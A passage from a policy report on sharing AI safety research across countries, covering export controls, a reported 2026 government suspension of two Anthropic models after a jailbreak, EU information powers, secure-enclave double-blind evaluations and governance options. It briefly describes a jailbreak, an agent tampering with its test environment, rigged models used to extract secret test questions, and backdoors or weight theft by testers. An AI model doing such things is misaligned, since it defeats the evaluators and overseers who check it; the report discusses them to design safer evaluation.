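The American rules still apply to controlled technology after it leaves the United States. If the UK institute received such technology and sent it on to Japan, that would be a re-export and might need American permission. Showing the technology to a French employee in London can also count as a re-export to France. A paper the institute wrote from its own work would normally be outside the American rules, but Britain and the European Union have their own export controls, with similar exemptions for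 public information and basic scientific research.

### How a closed platform can bring a paper under the rules

Information counts as published when the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Posting a paper on an open website is enough. The exemption for fundamental research covers results that researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Researchers may let a sponsor check that a paper does not reveal the sponsor's secrets, but they could lose the exemption if the sponsor could forbid publication altogether.

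Suppose American researchers have found a reliable way to make models write programs that break through a computer's defences. They could share the paper in several ways:

| How they share the paper | Do the export rules cover it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Post it on an open website | No | Anyone may read it, including people in China |
| Send it to a journal, intending to publish | No | Foreign reviewers need no licence |
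| Keep it on a members-only platform | Probably | The need for a licence depends on the contents and on each reader |
| Give it to a government, which classifies it | The exemptions no longer apply | Only approved readers with security clearance may see it |

Researchers who restrict access to their findings can therefore face more legal work than those who publish openly. A members-only platform exposes research to fewer attackers than an open website does, but its users may need an export licence. Sharing research under any Traffic Light Protocol label except TLP:CLEAR can also create the need for a licence.

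If the researchers lose the exemption, whether they need a licence would depend on three further questions. Most papers on testing or aligning models would probably fall under EAR99 and could go to Britain or Japan without a licence. The paper in the example is riskier because the control list includes some technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats the protections on a computer. But the rules make allowances for people who report software flaws or respond to cyber incidents.

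An institute could lower the legal risk by declaring from the start that it intends to publish and setting a date. Drafts that authors send to co-authors and reviewers already count as published if they are meant for publication. It is less clear that this would protect a paper that members read for six months under a promise not to pass it on. A platform would need an official answer from BIS before promising researchers that it was legally safe to use.

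### The short life of the control on model weights

In January 2025 the United States began to control the weights of the most advanced closed models directly, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS presented the control as necessary for national security. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the rule required a licence to send covered weights to any destination, with exceptions for validated users and low-risk destinations that met security conditions. It applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm, adds that it excluded open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models whenever a better open-weight model appeared.

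Companies never had to comply in practice. Two days before the main requirements were due to take effect, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the government was withdrawing the rule. But the Commerce Department did not complete its formal repeal. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the department's decision not to enforce the rule and concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury, a law firm, warned that the original controls were still legally in force and that the government had five years to pursue violations.

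The uncertainty ended when a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and removes the specific control on model weights. As of early December, no entry on the control list specifically covers the weights of frontier models. The general limits on recipients and uses still apply, and any order about a particular model would also apply.

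The replacement rule mainly covers chips. BIS (2026) says it should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. A shared research platform that ran large experiments for a Chinese company could fall under this rule even if it shared no model weights.

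### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict a model even though it had no rule on model weights that it was willing to enforce. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reports that only selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers could use Mythos 5.

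Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the company did not try to separate users by nationality. That would have been hard in a few hours, since many requests come from other companies' software rather than from logged-in people.

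The legal basis is only partly public. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued an export control directive, and National Law Review calls the directive the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. Anthropic mentioned "national security authorities" in its statement but did not name a regulation. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can notify a single company that a given export needs a licence, and the directive may have relied on that power.

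Applying export law to the use of a model is a considerable step, because someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but no weights or source code. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power is not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. If using a model counts as receiving controlled technology, an American company may need to check the nationality of everyone who uses its models.

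The government's reason also remains unclear. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) also reported that officials had found ways round the safeguards. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) instead notes that the restrictions followed a Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and says that the company never received an explanation. Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak sound trivial, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge.

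Zafar reported on 1 July that the department had lifted the controls and that Anthropic had restored access. The suspension therefore lasted just under three weeks.

The UK institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Its British staff are foreign nationals, and Anthropic's account of the order mentions no exception for allied governments, so the institute probably lost access. No public source confirms this, and the institute may have had a private arrangement. Either way, it would have kept the results it already had. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so some of the people best placed to fix the jailbreak may have been unable to work on it. A good relationship with the company does not secure a foreign institute's access if the American government can end it the same afternoon.

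### Secrecy between allies

To read a classified document, a person must have a security clearance and need the information. If the reader is foreign, the originating country must also have approved the reader's government. American agencies can mark a document as closed to all foreign nationals or list the countries that may receive it. Among intelligence partners, the country that produced a report normally controls who else receives it. If the United States gives Britain a classified test result, Britain has to ask before it tells Canada, even though all three belong to the Five Eyes.

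Secrecy rules can stop even close allies from sharing research. British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs in the United States during the Second World War, but an American law of 1946 then barred the US government from sharing nuclear weapons information with other countries, including Britain. British scientists had to repeat work the Americans had already done, though Britain still tested its own bomb in 1952. Close cooperation resumed only after Congress changed the law in 1958.

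Something similar could happen with tests of AI. NIST says that CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, and that experts from across the American government take part. Suppose CAISI finds in such a test that a model can help design a dangerous pathogen, while the UK institute, using different questions, finds that it cannot. Neither institute could find out why the results differ without seeing the other's questions, and both sets might be secret. The institutes read the model's answers together in the pilot exercise, but that would be far harder here, and a wrong score would matter much more.

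Intelligence agencies partly solve this problem by writing a less sensitive summary alongside the secret report, for wider distribution. An institute could do the same, stating in the summary which model it tested, how confident it is and what a partner should check. This works best if the authors plan the summary from the start, because someone with the right clearance must otherwise find and remove secret details throughout the finished report. Busy officials may prefer to send nothing.

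### What the European Union can demand and pass on

The European Union has the clearest legal power to obtain information from developers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand a developer's technical documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. It can also test general-purpose models through a remote connection or by other means, including access to source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents without undue delay.

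Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests, and to ask only for what is strictly necessary. It does not stop authorities from issuing warnings, including across borders. It also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an arrangement that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.

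That provision may not help the Network much. The UK institute and CAISI test models but do not regulate companies, so they may not count as "regulatory authorities" under the article. The Commission could instead deal with a regulator in each country, but Britain and the United States have no single regulator for frontier AI. The AI Office may therefore be able to make a company hand over a document but have no clear way to share it with the institute best able to understand it. It can more easily share its own test methods, or conclusions that contain no company secrets.

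### Would standard clauses, exemptions or mandatory reporting help?

The easiest improvement would be a standard contract clause allowing the institute to send scores and test conditions to named partners once the model is on sale, and to warn them at once about an urgent danger. Before the institute shares more sensitive material, the company could have ten days to object, with reasons. NIST has already published a standard form for one testing programme, the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*. It sets terms for companies that submit language models, including a promise that the government will not use the tests for oversight or certification. That promise probably makes companies more willing to take part, but a test of a dangerous ability is useful partly because a government might act on the result.

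Companies could still refuse the clause, and a small institute would have little power to insist on it. If several institutes asked for the same wording, a company would find it harder to play them off against each other. But no contract can override classification or an export order. Even a clause giving the UK institute full rights to test Fable 5 would not have restored its access on 12 June.

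An export exemption for safety research would mainly give certainty to researchers who now have to ask a lawyer, since most safety papers probably need no licence anyway. The allowances for reporting software flaws show that American rules can protect defensive work, and the AI Diffusion Rule made exceptions for low-risk destinations. But safety research is hard to define. If the exemption covered anything a company called safety work, the company could use it to send abroad a training method whose main effect was to make models more capable. A list of exempt activities, such as reporting a jailbreak or repeating a published test, would be narrower but easier to apply. The government would also have to promise not to suspend the exemption by letter, which it is unlikely to do for the most dangerous models.

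Mandatory reporting would help most with incidents, because a company could no longer wait until its investigation was complete before reporting. The European code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to send a first report within two to fifteen days of learning of a serious incident, depending on the harm. In the Medicare case, a report would have been due by 27 August even under the fifteen-day limit, two weeks before OpenAI told Australia. But that report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, although the flaw was in a server in Australia.

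Other reporting laws also make no provision for warning foreign governments. California's law on frontier AI, as enacted in 2025, requires companies to report critical safety incidents to a state office, generally within fifteen days. It lets officials pass the reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but not to foreign governments. A reporting law would protect people abroad only if it also required officials to warn the affected country, named a recipient for the warning and allowed officials to include the technical details needed for a repair. Officials could do this without disclosing the company's other information, since the owner of a vulnerable server needs to know where the vulnerability is but not how the company trained the model that found it.

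## How would a secure platform for shared research work?

"Secure platform" can mean a system for exchanging documents and warnings, for studying sensitive data without copying it, or for testing a model without receiving its weights. A government that buys one system for all three purposes will probably overpay for sending documents and still be unable to test a model.

Exchanging warnings needs little technology, and a prompt encrypted email to the right person would have been enough in the Medicare case. Studying data is harder. Suppose a company holds records of how criminals tried to misuse its model, and a foreign institute wants to know which methods are becoming more common. The institute can send a program to the company's computers, which run it and return monthly counts for each method without sharing any of the conversations. Testing a model is hardest because the company may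 want to keep its weights secret and the institute may want to keep its questions secret, but the weights and questions have to be on the same machine during the test.

Structured access means letting outsiders use or test a model or dataset under set limits without giving them a copy. The table lists what each task needs.

| Part | Exchanging documents and warnings | Studying data without copying it | Testing a model without its weights |
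|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Named contacts with secure logins | Named researchers with an approved project | Named testers, plus checks on the machine and its code |
| Access levels | Set for each document and reader | Set for each dataset and type of question | From sending prompts up to reading internals |
| Storage | Encrypted copies with each recipient | Data stays with its owner | Temporary copies on a protected machine |
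| Logging | Who opened or forwarded what | Every program and result | Every approval, run and release |
| Review of outputs | Check the label before forwarding | Check that totals don't expose individuals | Release only what both sides agreed |
| Removing a member | Close the account and ask for copies back | Close the account and stop running programs | Cancel the logins and delete the temporary copies |

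Removing a member protects shared research much better if the member never had a copy of it. An institute that leaves a document exchange keeps every file it downloaded, whatever it promised, but an institute that leaves a testing platform keeps only its test results.

Even a simple document exchange needs staff. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, an online forum proposal, describes a hub where anyone could submit sensitive research but few people could read it. Those few would tell researchers when two of them were working on the same problem. Access could not depend on seniority alone, because a senior researcher at one company should not automatically see a competitor's secrets. The proposal's author later asked about a dozen people and found nobody keen to coordinate, and also expected staff at large organisations to submit only what they would have published anyway.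 A dozen people is a small sample, and governments can pay people to do dull work, but a platform without coordinators would probably stay empty.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Testers with black-box access send prompts to a model and read its answers. With grey-box access they also see some of its workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and they may be able to train it further on their own examples. White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt), the training data and the design documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current outside evaluations.

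If a developer trains a model not to reveal how to make a toxin, a black-box tester cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists suppressed abilities and badly removed hazardous knowledge among the problems that black-box testing cannot reliably detect. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, likewise argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks. But testers who can read a model's weights may also be able to steal them.

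The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce on this trade-off. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the results of three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts. The paper rates each type of access by how much it contributes to different security risks. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means that the access helps considerably, and "low" means that it helps only indirectly. The table shows a selection of these ratings, with a dash where the paper gives none.

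| What the tester can do | Theft of the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access left open too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | High | — |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| See evaluation data and results | — | Medium | High | — |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

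Every type of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only send prompts might collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the model's internals the most dangerous, because an attacker could plant a backdoor that affects every later user. They consider prompting the model and viewing evaluation data and results the least dangerous overall, but they rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for test results. Even a platform that stores only results therefore needs good protection.

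Stolen logins and unclosed accounts make every other risk worse. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, only the access a test requires, and logins that expire automatically. Developers would provide most of the technical protection. Developers and evaluators would share responsibility for training staff, reviewing session logs, destroying data afterwards and closing accounts. Evaluators would also have to report dangerous abilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours.

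Their strongest example of why copies are risky is Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved researchers without restricting access to the weights. The full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, and Meta's checks on the researchers could not stop it from spreading further.

More broadly, the taskforce recommends agreeing on common terms for levels of access, developing shared security standards and revising the ratings as real incidents show which risks matter. It wants frameworks in different countries to be compatible, so that an evaluator working across borders doesn't face contradictory rules. RUSI's summary adds that security concerns should not delay safety-critical evaluation.

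The common terms would help, but the ratings are expert judgements and the taskforce calls them indicative. Google funded the project, which covered only closed models and evaluators outside government. The report does not try to define "sufficient access", the phrase in the European code of practice that developers and evaluators are most likely to argue about, so a company and an institute could adopt the whole framework and still disagree about whether the institute may read a model's activations.

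Evaluators could instead work on the developer's premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that some developers may give them deeper access there. Evaluators on site can also watch how staff make decisions, which no remote platform allows. However, a foreign institute's visit to an American company could count as a deemed export, so this arrangement doesn't avoid the legal problem.

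### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on data that the machine's owner cannot read. The manufacturer puts a unique secret in each chip, and the chip uses it to derive a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

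Users also need to know what the enclave is running. Attestation gives them cryptographic evidence that a particular machine is running a particular piece of code. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs a report listing these hashes. The report must include a random number sent by the user, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

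A fingerprint is useful only if the user knows what it should be. Ideally, anyone could rebuild the software from its public source code and get an identical file with the same fingerprint. Some of the chip's lowest-level software is secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that part.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) avoid calling the result a system without trust. The cloud company and the chip maker could still defeat it by working together. An enclave can also run a bad program exactly as written. If the approved software emails every question to the company, attestation will only confirm that this software is running, so someone competent has to read the code first.

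### A test with two secrets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each side needs information that the other wants to hide. Suppose Canada's institute has 200 secret questions about dangerous pathogens, and an American company has an unreleased model. If the company receives the questions, they may end up in its training data. If the institute receives the weights, a thief has a second place to look for them. Trask and colleagues describe a way round this, which in the example would work as follows:

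1. The two sides agree on the test, the result to release and who will receive it. Here both will learn the number of correct answers.
2. One side rents a machine with an enclave. This lets it switch the machine off, but gives it no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report and checks the fingerprints before sending anything secret.
4. Each side can supply a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model or invented questions in the right format, so that the other can write code that fits.
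5. The company uploads its weights and the code that runs them. The institute uploads its questions and the code that marks the answers. Both use encrypted connections.
6. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test, releases the score and shuts down, deleting the questions and weights it held.

Letting each side read the other's code could expose trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only basic operations from an approved list. The list could include adding two tables of numbers, but not opening an internet connection. A program checks the hidden parts and certifies that they use only approved operations. The Canadians would then know that the hidden code couldn't send their questions out, even without knowing exactly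 what it did.

They would still not know which model they had tested, because attestation identifies the software but not the weights. The weights are secret, so the company could load a weaker or better-behaved version than the one it plans to sell. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list certainty about the weights among the benefits of enclaves, but this requires an extra step. The enclave could publish a fingerprint of the weights, and the company could later prove that its public service runs weights with the same fingerprint. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would verify that a test ran on the relevant model without revealing its details. Until companies provide such proof, an institute could at least ask the tested model and the public one the same harmless questions and compare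 the answers.

### What the pilots showed

OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, free software that handles the uploads and approvals in such a test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. The pilot used GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio to avoid risking real secrets. It ran on an Nvidia H100, an AI chip, in Microsoft's cloud.

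The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% writing, reading and approving the computation. The participants wanted something simpler to check, like the lock symbol in a web browser. The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but not that either would trust it with anything valuable.

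Google DeepMind took that step in August 2026 with two pilot tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one, AVERI, an American institute for auditing AI, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety test owned by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts, which no model had processed before, covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

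The Singapore pilot closely resembles the Canadian example, with a government institute and a foreign company each keeping a real secret. The technical report doesn't give the model's scores, so outsiders can judge the procedure but not the results.

The protection also had gaps, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Rewriting Google's software with only open components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file. Google's services signed and checked the attestation report. The security argument assumes that the cloud company has little reason to cheat, but Google also owned the model and helped to verify the machine. There is no sign that Google cheated, but an institute that distrusted it would have had little more reason to trust this set-up than to trust Google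 itself.

The extra protection may also be modest. Isaac, Messing and Lum write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that contracts and a policy of keeping no logs have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues still worry about accidental leaks, and cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. But that research covered public tests, which are much easier to leak than secret ones. Enclaves are probably most useful where a contract is hard to enforce, such as between an institute and a company in different countries.

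Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried the more ambitious task of reading a model's internals inside an enclave. It used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips, with software from the UK institute that copies out activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave made this work 33% to 38% slower. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave service, so they benefit if the method looks practical. But their measurements suggest a larger slowdown than that range. The table gives the times from their detailed comparison.

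| Way of running the model | Without an enclave | With an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a shortcut that replays recorded instructions | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds |
| With the shortcut off | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds |
| With the shortcut off and activations copied out | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds |

The tester waits nearly five times as long as someone running the model normally without an enclave, mostly because the tool for reading activations cannot use the shortcut. Better software could keep the shortcut for the parts of the model that the tester is not examining. In ordinary use, an enclave adds little overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts it below 7% for a small Llama model and near zero for a larger one.

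None of the three pilot accounts gives a financial cost. In 2026, Trask and colleagues named legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, and the 2024 pilot had found much the same. Standard contracts and code that several institutes have inspected would probably save more time than faster chips.

### How much a result gives away

An enclave protects the questions and the weights only as well as its output does. The most that an output can reveal depends on how many different results are possible. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and if *N* results are possible, learning which one occurred gives at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. A test of 200 questions has 201 possible scores, including zero, so the score carries at most

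log<sub>2</sub>(201) ≈ 7.65 bits

If the enclave releases a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, it can reveal up to 200 bits. Full answers can reveal far more. The last row of the table is based on an assumed length of 500 tokens per answer, with 100,000 possible choices for each token.

| What the enclave releases | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5% | 4.39 bits |
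| Number of correct answers | 7.65 bits |
| A mark for each of 200 answers | 200 bits |
| The full text of 200 answers | About 1.7 million bits |

Scores contain far too little information for a thief to steal a model's weights from them. If each of 744 billion parameters takes 8 bits, the weights take about 6 trillion bits, and a thief would need roughly 780 billion scores to extract them all. The test questions are easier to steal. A dishonest company could load a rigged model that answers "A" to everything, so that the score shows how many of the right answers are "A". It could then load one that answers only questions mentioning a particular virus. A score above zero would reveal that the test covers that virus.

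Several scores together can reveal more than each does separately. Suppose the model always answers the same question in the same way. If it scores 120 on the full test and 119 when the tester removes question 57, it must have answered question 57 correctly. Ten scores can carry up to 76.5 bits of information, and 27 are enough in principle to show which of the 200 questions the model answered correctly. The two sides should therefore agree on a total limit across all runs and refuse tests that differ by only a question or two. The limit has to cover partners who pool their results, because five institutes with ten runs each could otherwise learn what fifty runs reveal.

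Counting bits measures how much information leaves the machine, but not how valuable it is. A single bit confirming that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen might be worth more to a rival than a thousand marks on a mathematics test. The count also leaves out anything the machine reveals by accident, such as how long the test took.

Releasing too little can also leave testers unable to explain their results. The institutes in the Network's pilot exercise could not have learned from the scores alone why their mathematics results differed. Testers can partly solve this by first running harmless practice questions with full logs, then releasing only the score for the secret questions. In Google DeepMind's pilot with AVERI, the evaluators read the full responses. The company probably lost little by this, since Gemini's users see its responses every day.

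Activations are a bigger problem because one layer produces 128,000 bits per token if the model represents each token with 8,000 numbers of 16 bits. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives testers useful signals without the weights, along with limits on how much they can extract. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests putting a trusted AI model inside the protected machine to do the work of a human go-between. The model could read the transcripts and write a summary, but the text of a summary can carry a lot of information, and either side might try to trick the model into revealing too much.

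### What can go wrong

Enclaves have had serious flaws. The 2024 pilot's account mentions attacks that read data from a processor's internal buffers, attacks that deliberately cause faults, and side channels, which reveal secrets through signals such as timing or power use. Large models need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between the chips could reveal how a company designed its model. The pilots with real secrets used a small model, so they provide little evidence about this danger.

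Physical access is another weakness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a trend towards enclaves that run fast but don't protect against physical attacks. If the machine is in the company's data centre, the institute therefore has to trust the company not to tamper with it. A data centre in a third country might suit both sides better, as long as both trust its owner.

Ordinary software mistakes can also undo the protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review of a system that processes private messages in enclaves. The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough to let attackers get round the privacy protection. One lesson was not to trust data that the attestation fingerprint does not cover. For example, if a program reads its settings from a file outside the fingerprint, an attacker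 could change the program's behaviour without changing the fingerprint. A small institute would probably make at least as many mistakes as WhatsApp's owner, Meta, which is one of the world's richest technology companies.

Insiders are harder to stop, because no enclave can prevent an authorised person from photographing a result or remembering a question. Logs help find the culprit afterwards, and requiring two people to approve each release makes theft harder, though it slows the work.

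The pilots relied on American technology throughout. Nvidia made the AI chips, Intel or AMD made the processors, and Microsoft or Google ran the clouds in the two OpenMined projects. Enclave users trust these companies not to collude, and foreign users must also trust the American government not to order them to collude. The sudden suspension of Fable 5 suggests that even allies have reason to worry about this. Using chips from several countries would reduce the dependence, but testers would have more hardware and software to check.

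Enclaves also suit some tests better than others. A fixed list of questions is easy to load, but an agent being tested on hacking needs tools, a simulated network and many hours. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could reveal an agent trying to tamper with its own test environment, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But the system they describe takes fingerprints as the software loads, so to detect tampering it would have to keep taking them during the test. *AI Security Priorities* adds that protection has to cover the whole process, including incoming prompts and outgoing results.

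### One central store or many local ones

A platform can keep everyone's material in one central store, or it can be federated, which means that each member keeps its own material and programs are sent to the data. A central store is easier to search, update and monitor. Its main disadvantage is that a single break-in could expose every member's test questions and results.

Suppose ten institutes hold equally valuable material. If they keep it all in one central store, which has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, they run the same chance of losing everything. If they keep it in ten separate stores, each with the same risk, the yearly chance of at least one break-in rises to about 18%, but each break-in exposes only a tenth of the material. The average loss is the same in both cases. Federation makes small losses more common and a total loss much less likely, which is preferable if the combined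 material would be especially useful to an attacker.

Either design could easily be the safer one. A central store can pay for better security, but it also attracts more skilled attackers. Small institutes may protect their own stores badly. And if all ten use the same software, one flaw could expose every store at once, so the break-ins would not be independent.

Medicine already uses the federated approach. MedPerf, a platform from MLCommons, tests medical AI on private data that never leaves the institution holding it. PySyft works similarly, with each member running its own server. A two-secret test is a compromise, since the weights and questions stay with their owners most of the time but are briefly copied to one machine, which then deletes its copies.

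A federated design seems better for AI institutes' test questions, transcripts and incident data. The institutes could share a central list of what exists and whom to ask, although an attacker might learn where to look from the titles alone. Urgent warnings are an exception, because a defender who has to apply for access may get them too late.

Many parts of a secure platform already exist, but the more demanding ones are still pilots or proposals. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves as evidence that the method is becoming practical. TikTok offers ManaTEE, an open-source tool that lets a developer prove its model's performance without revealing the model.

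| Tool or method | Task | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted messages to named contacts | Warnings and documents | In general use |
| Private hub for sensitive alignment research | Documents | Proposal without volunteers to run it |
| MedPerf | Studying data where it is | In use for medical AI |
| PySyft and ManaTEE | Running approved code on secret material | Available as open source |
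| Cloud enclaves for language models | Running a model privately | Commercial services |
| Test with secret questions and secret weights | Testing a model | Pilots with one small model |
| Reading activations inside an enclave | Testing a model | Pilot with GLM-5.1 |
| Controls on how much testers can extract from internals | Testing a model | Proposal, partly tried by Pour Demain |
| AI model as a trusted go-between | Reviewing outputs | Proposal |
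| Hardware that proves which model a test used | Testing a model | Proposal |

An institute could set up the contacts for warnings this month with tools it already has. Repeating the Singapore pilot with another company would take longer, mainly because the lawyers and engineers would have to agree on the code. A useful next pilot would use a machine that the model's owner does not control and software that the institute can inspect completely.

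## Who should run the sharing, and who should be admitted?

Even a secure platform needs people to decide who gets a login, what they may read and what happens when something leaks. Governments, companies and researchers have tried or proposed five ways to organise these decisions. The table describes a typical version of each.

| Design | Host | Who pays | Who admits members | Who decides on release | After a leak |
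|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open library | An institute or non-profit | The host and contributors | Nobody, since anyone can use it | Each contributor | The host removes the file, but copies remain |
| Network with an inner and an outer circle | A small secretariat | Member governments | The inner circle | The institute that supplied the item | The inner circle can demote the member |
| Channel among close allies | Each ally's own agencies | Each ally | All the allies together | The country that produced the item | That country investigates and may stop sharing |
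| Company forum | An industry non-profit | Member companies | Existing members | The company that supplied the item | The company can use its contract or push for expulsion |
| Joint laboratory or international body | A new organisation | Member states, perhaps with companies | A governing council | The council | The organisation investigates and limits staff access |

A country can use several of these at once. Britain publishes its test software, coordinates the Network and exchanges intelligence with the Five Eyes.

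### An open library

An open library costs little and reaches countries that no club would admit. Its main weakness is that it can't include anything dangerous. Upkeep is also a problem, because somebody has to repair the software and replace test questions that developers have trained their models on.

Governments discussed a library of this kind, the Trusted AI Commons, around the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was meant to collect tools, tests and good practices that any country could adapt. By early December, no government seems to have announced that the commons was operating or named a budget for it. Testers can get tools such as Inspect directly from the institutes that make them, so a commons that only listed existing tools would add little. It would be more useful if it paid people to adapt tests to languages their developers don't speak.

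### A network with an inner and an outer circle

Adan and colleagues proposed giving the Network three kinds of member. Core members would be countries with established institutes and strong cybersecurity, and they would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is newer, would join working groups and see selected material but not vote. Companies, universities and international organisations could be observers on particular projects. Projects with a fixed end date would let the Network try out a new partner without admitting it permanently.

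This design is the easiest to start with, because the Network already exists and its members have worked together. Its main weakness is that the Network has no power over companies. Adan and colleagues thought companies cooperate with the British and American institutes largely because those governments can put pressure on them. They also advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, partly because some members have weaker security.

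CSIS recommended that members' influence should match their contributions of money, time and expertise. That would reward institutes for doing the work, but it would also give the most influence to the United States and Britain, which already have the best access to models. CSIS openly wanted the United States to lead, and Microsoft supported its report. Contributions are also hard to compare. For example, it is unclear how much money Kenya's grading of answers in Kiswahili should count for.

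The Network also needs a permanent home. The Future Society, a non-profit, compares three options in *Safer together*, an article for the OECD's website on AI policy. If members take turns as host, no country dominates, but the agenda may drift and each new host has to learn the job. A permanent host country provides continuity, but other members may suspect it of bias. An organisation such as the UN or the OECD could offer legal immunity and a funding formula based on national income, but it might react slowly to new dangers and find it harder to work with companies.

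Britain's role as coordinator is closest to the second option. That seems sensible for now, since its institute has the staff and knows the tests. However, *Safer together* warns that institutes that specialise and rely on one another could suffer badly if a political change ended the cooperation. The smaller American role in the later joint tests suggests this worry is realistic. The Network could reduce the danger by keeping copies of its records and software in at least two countries.

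### A channel among close allies

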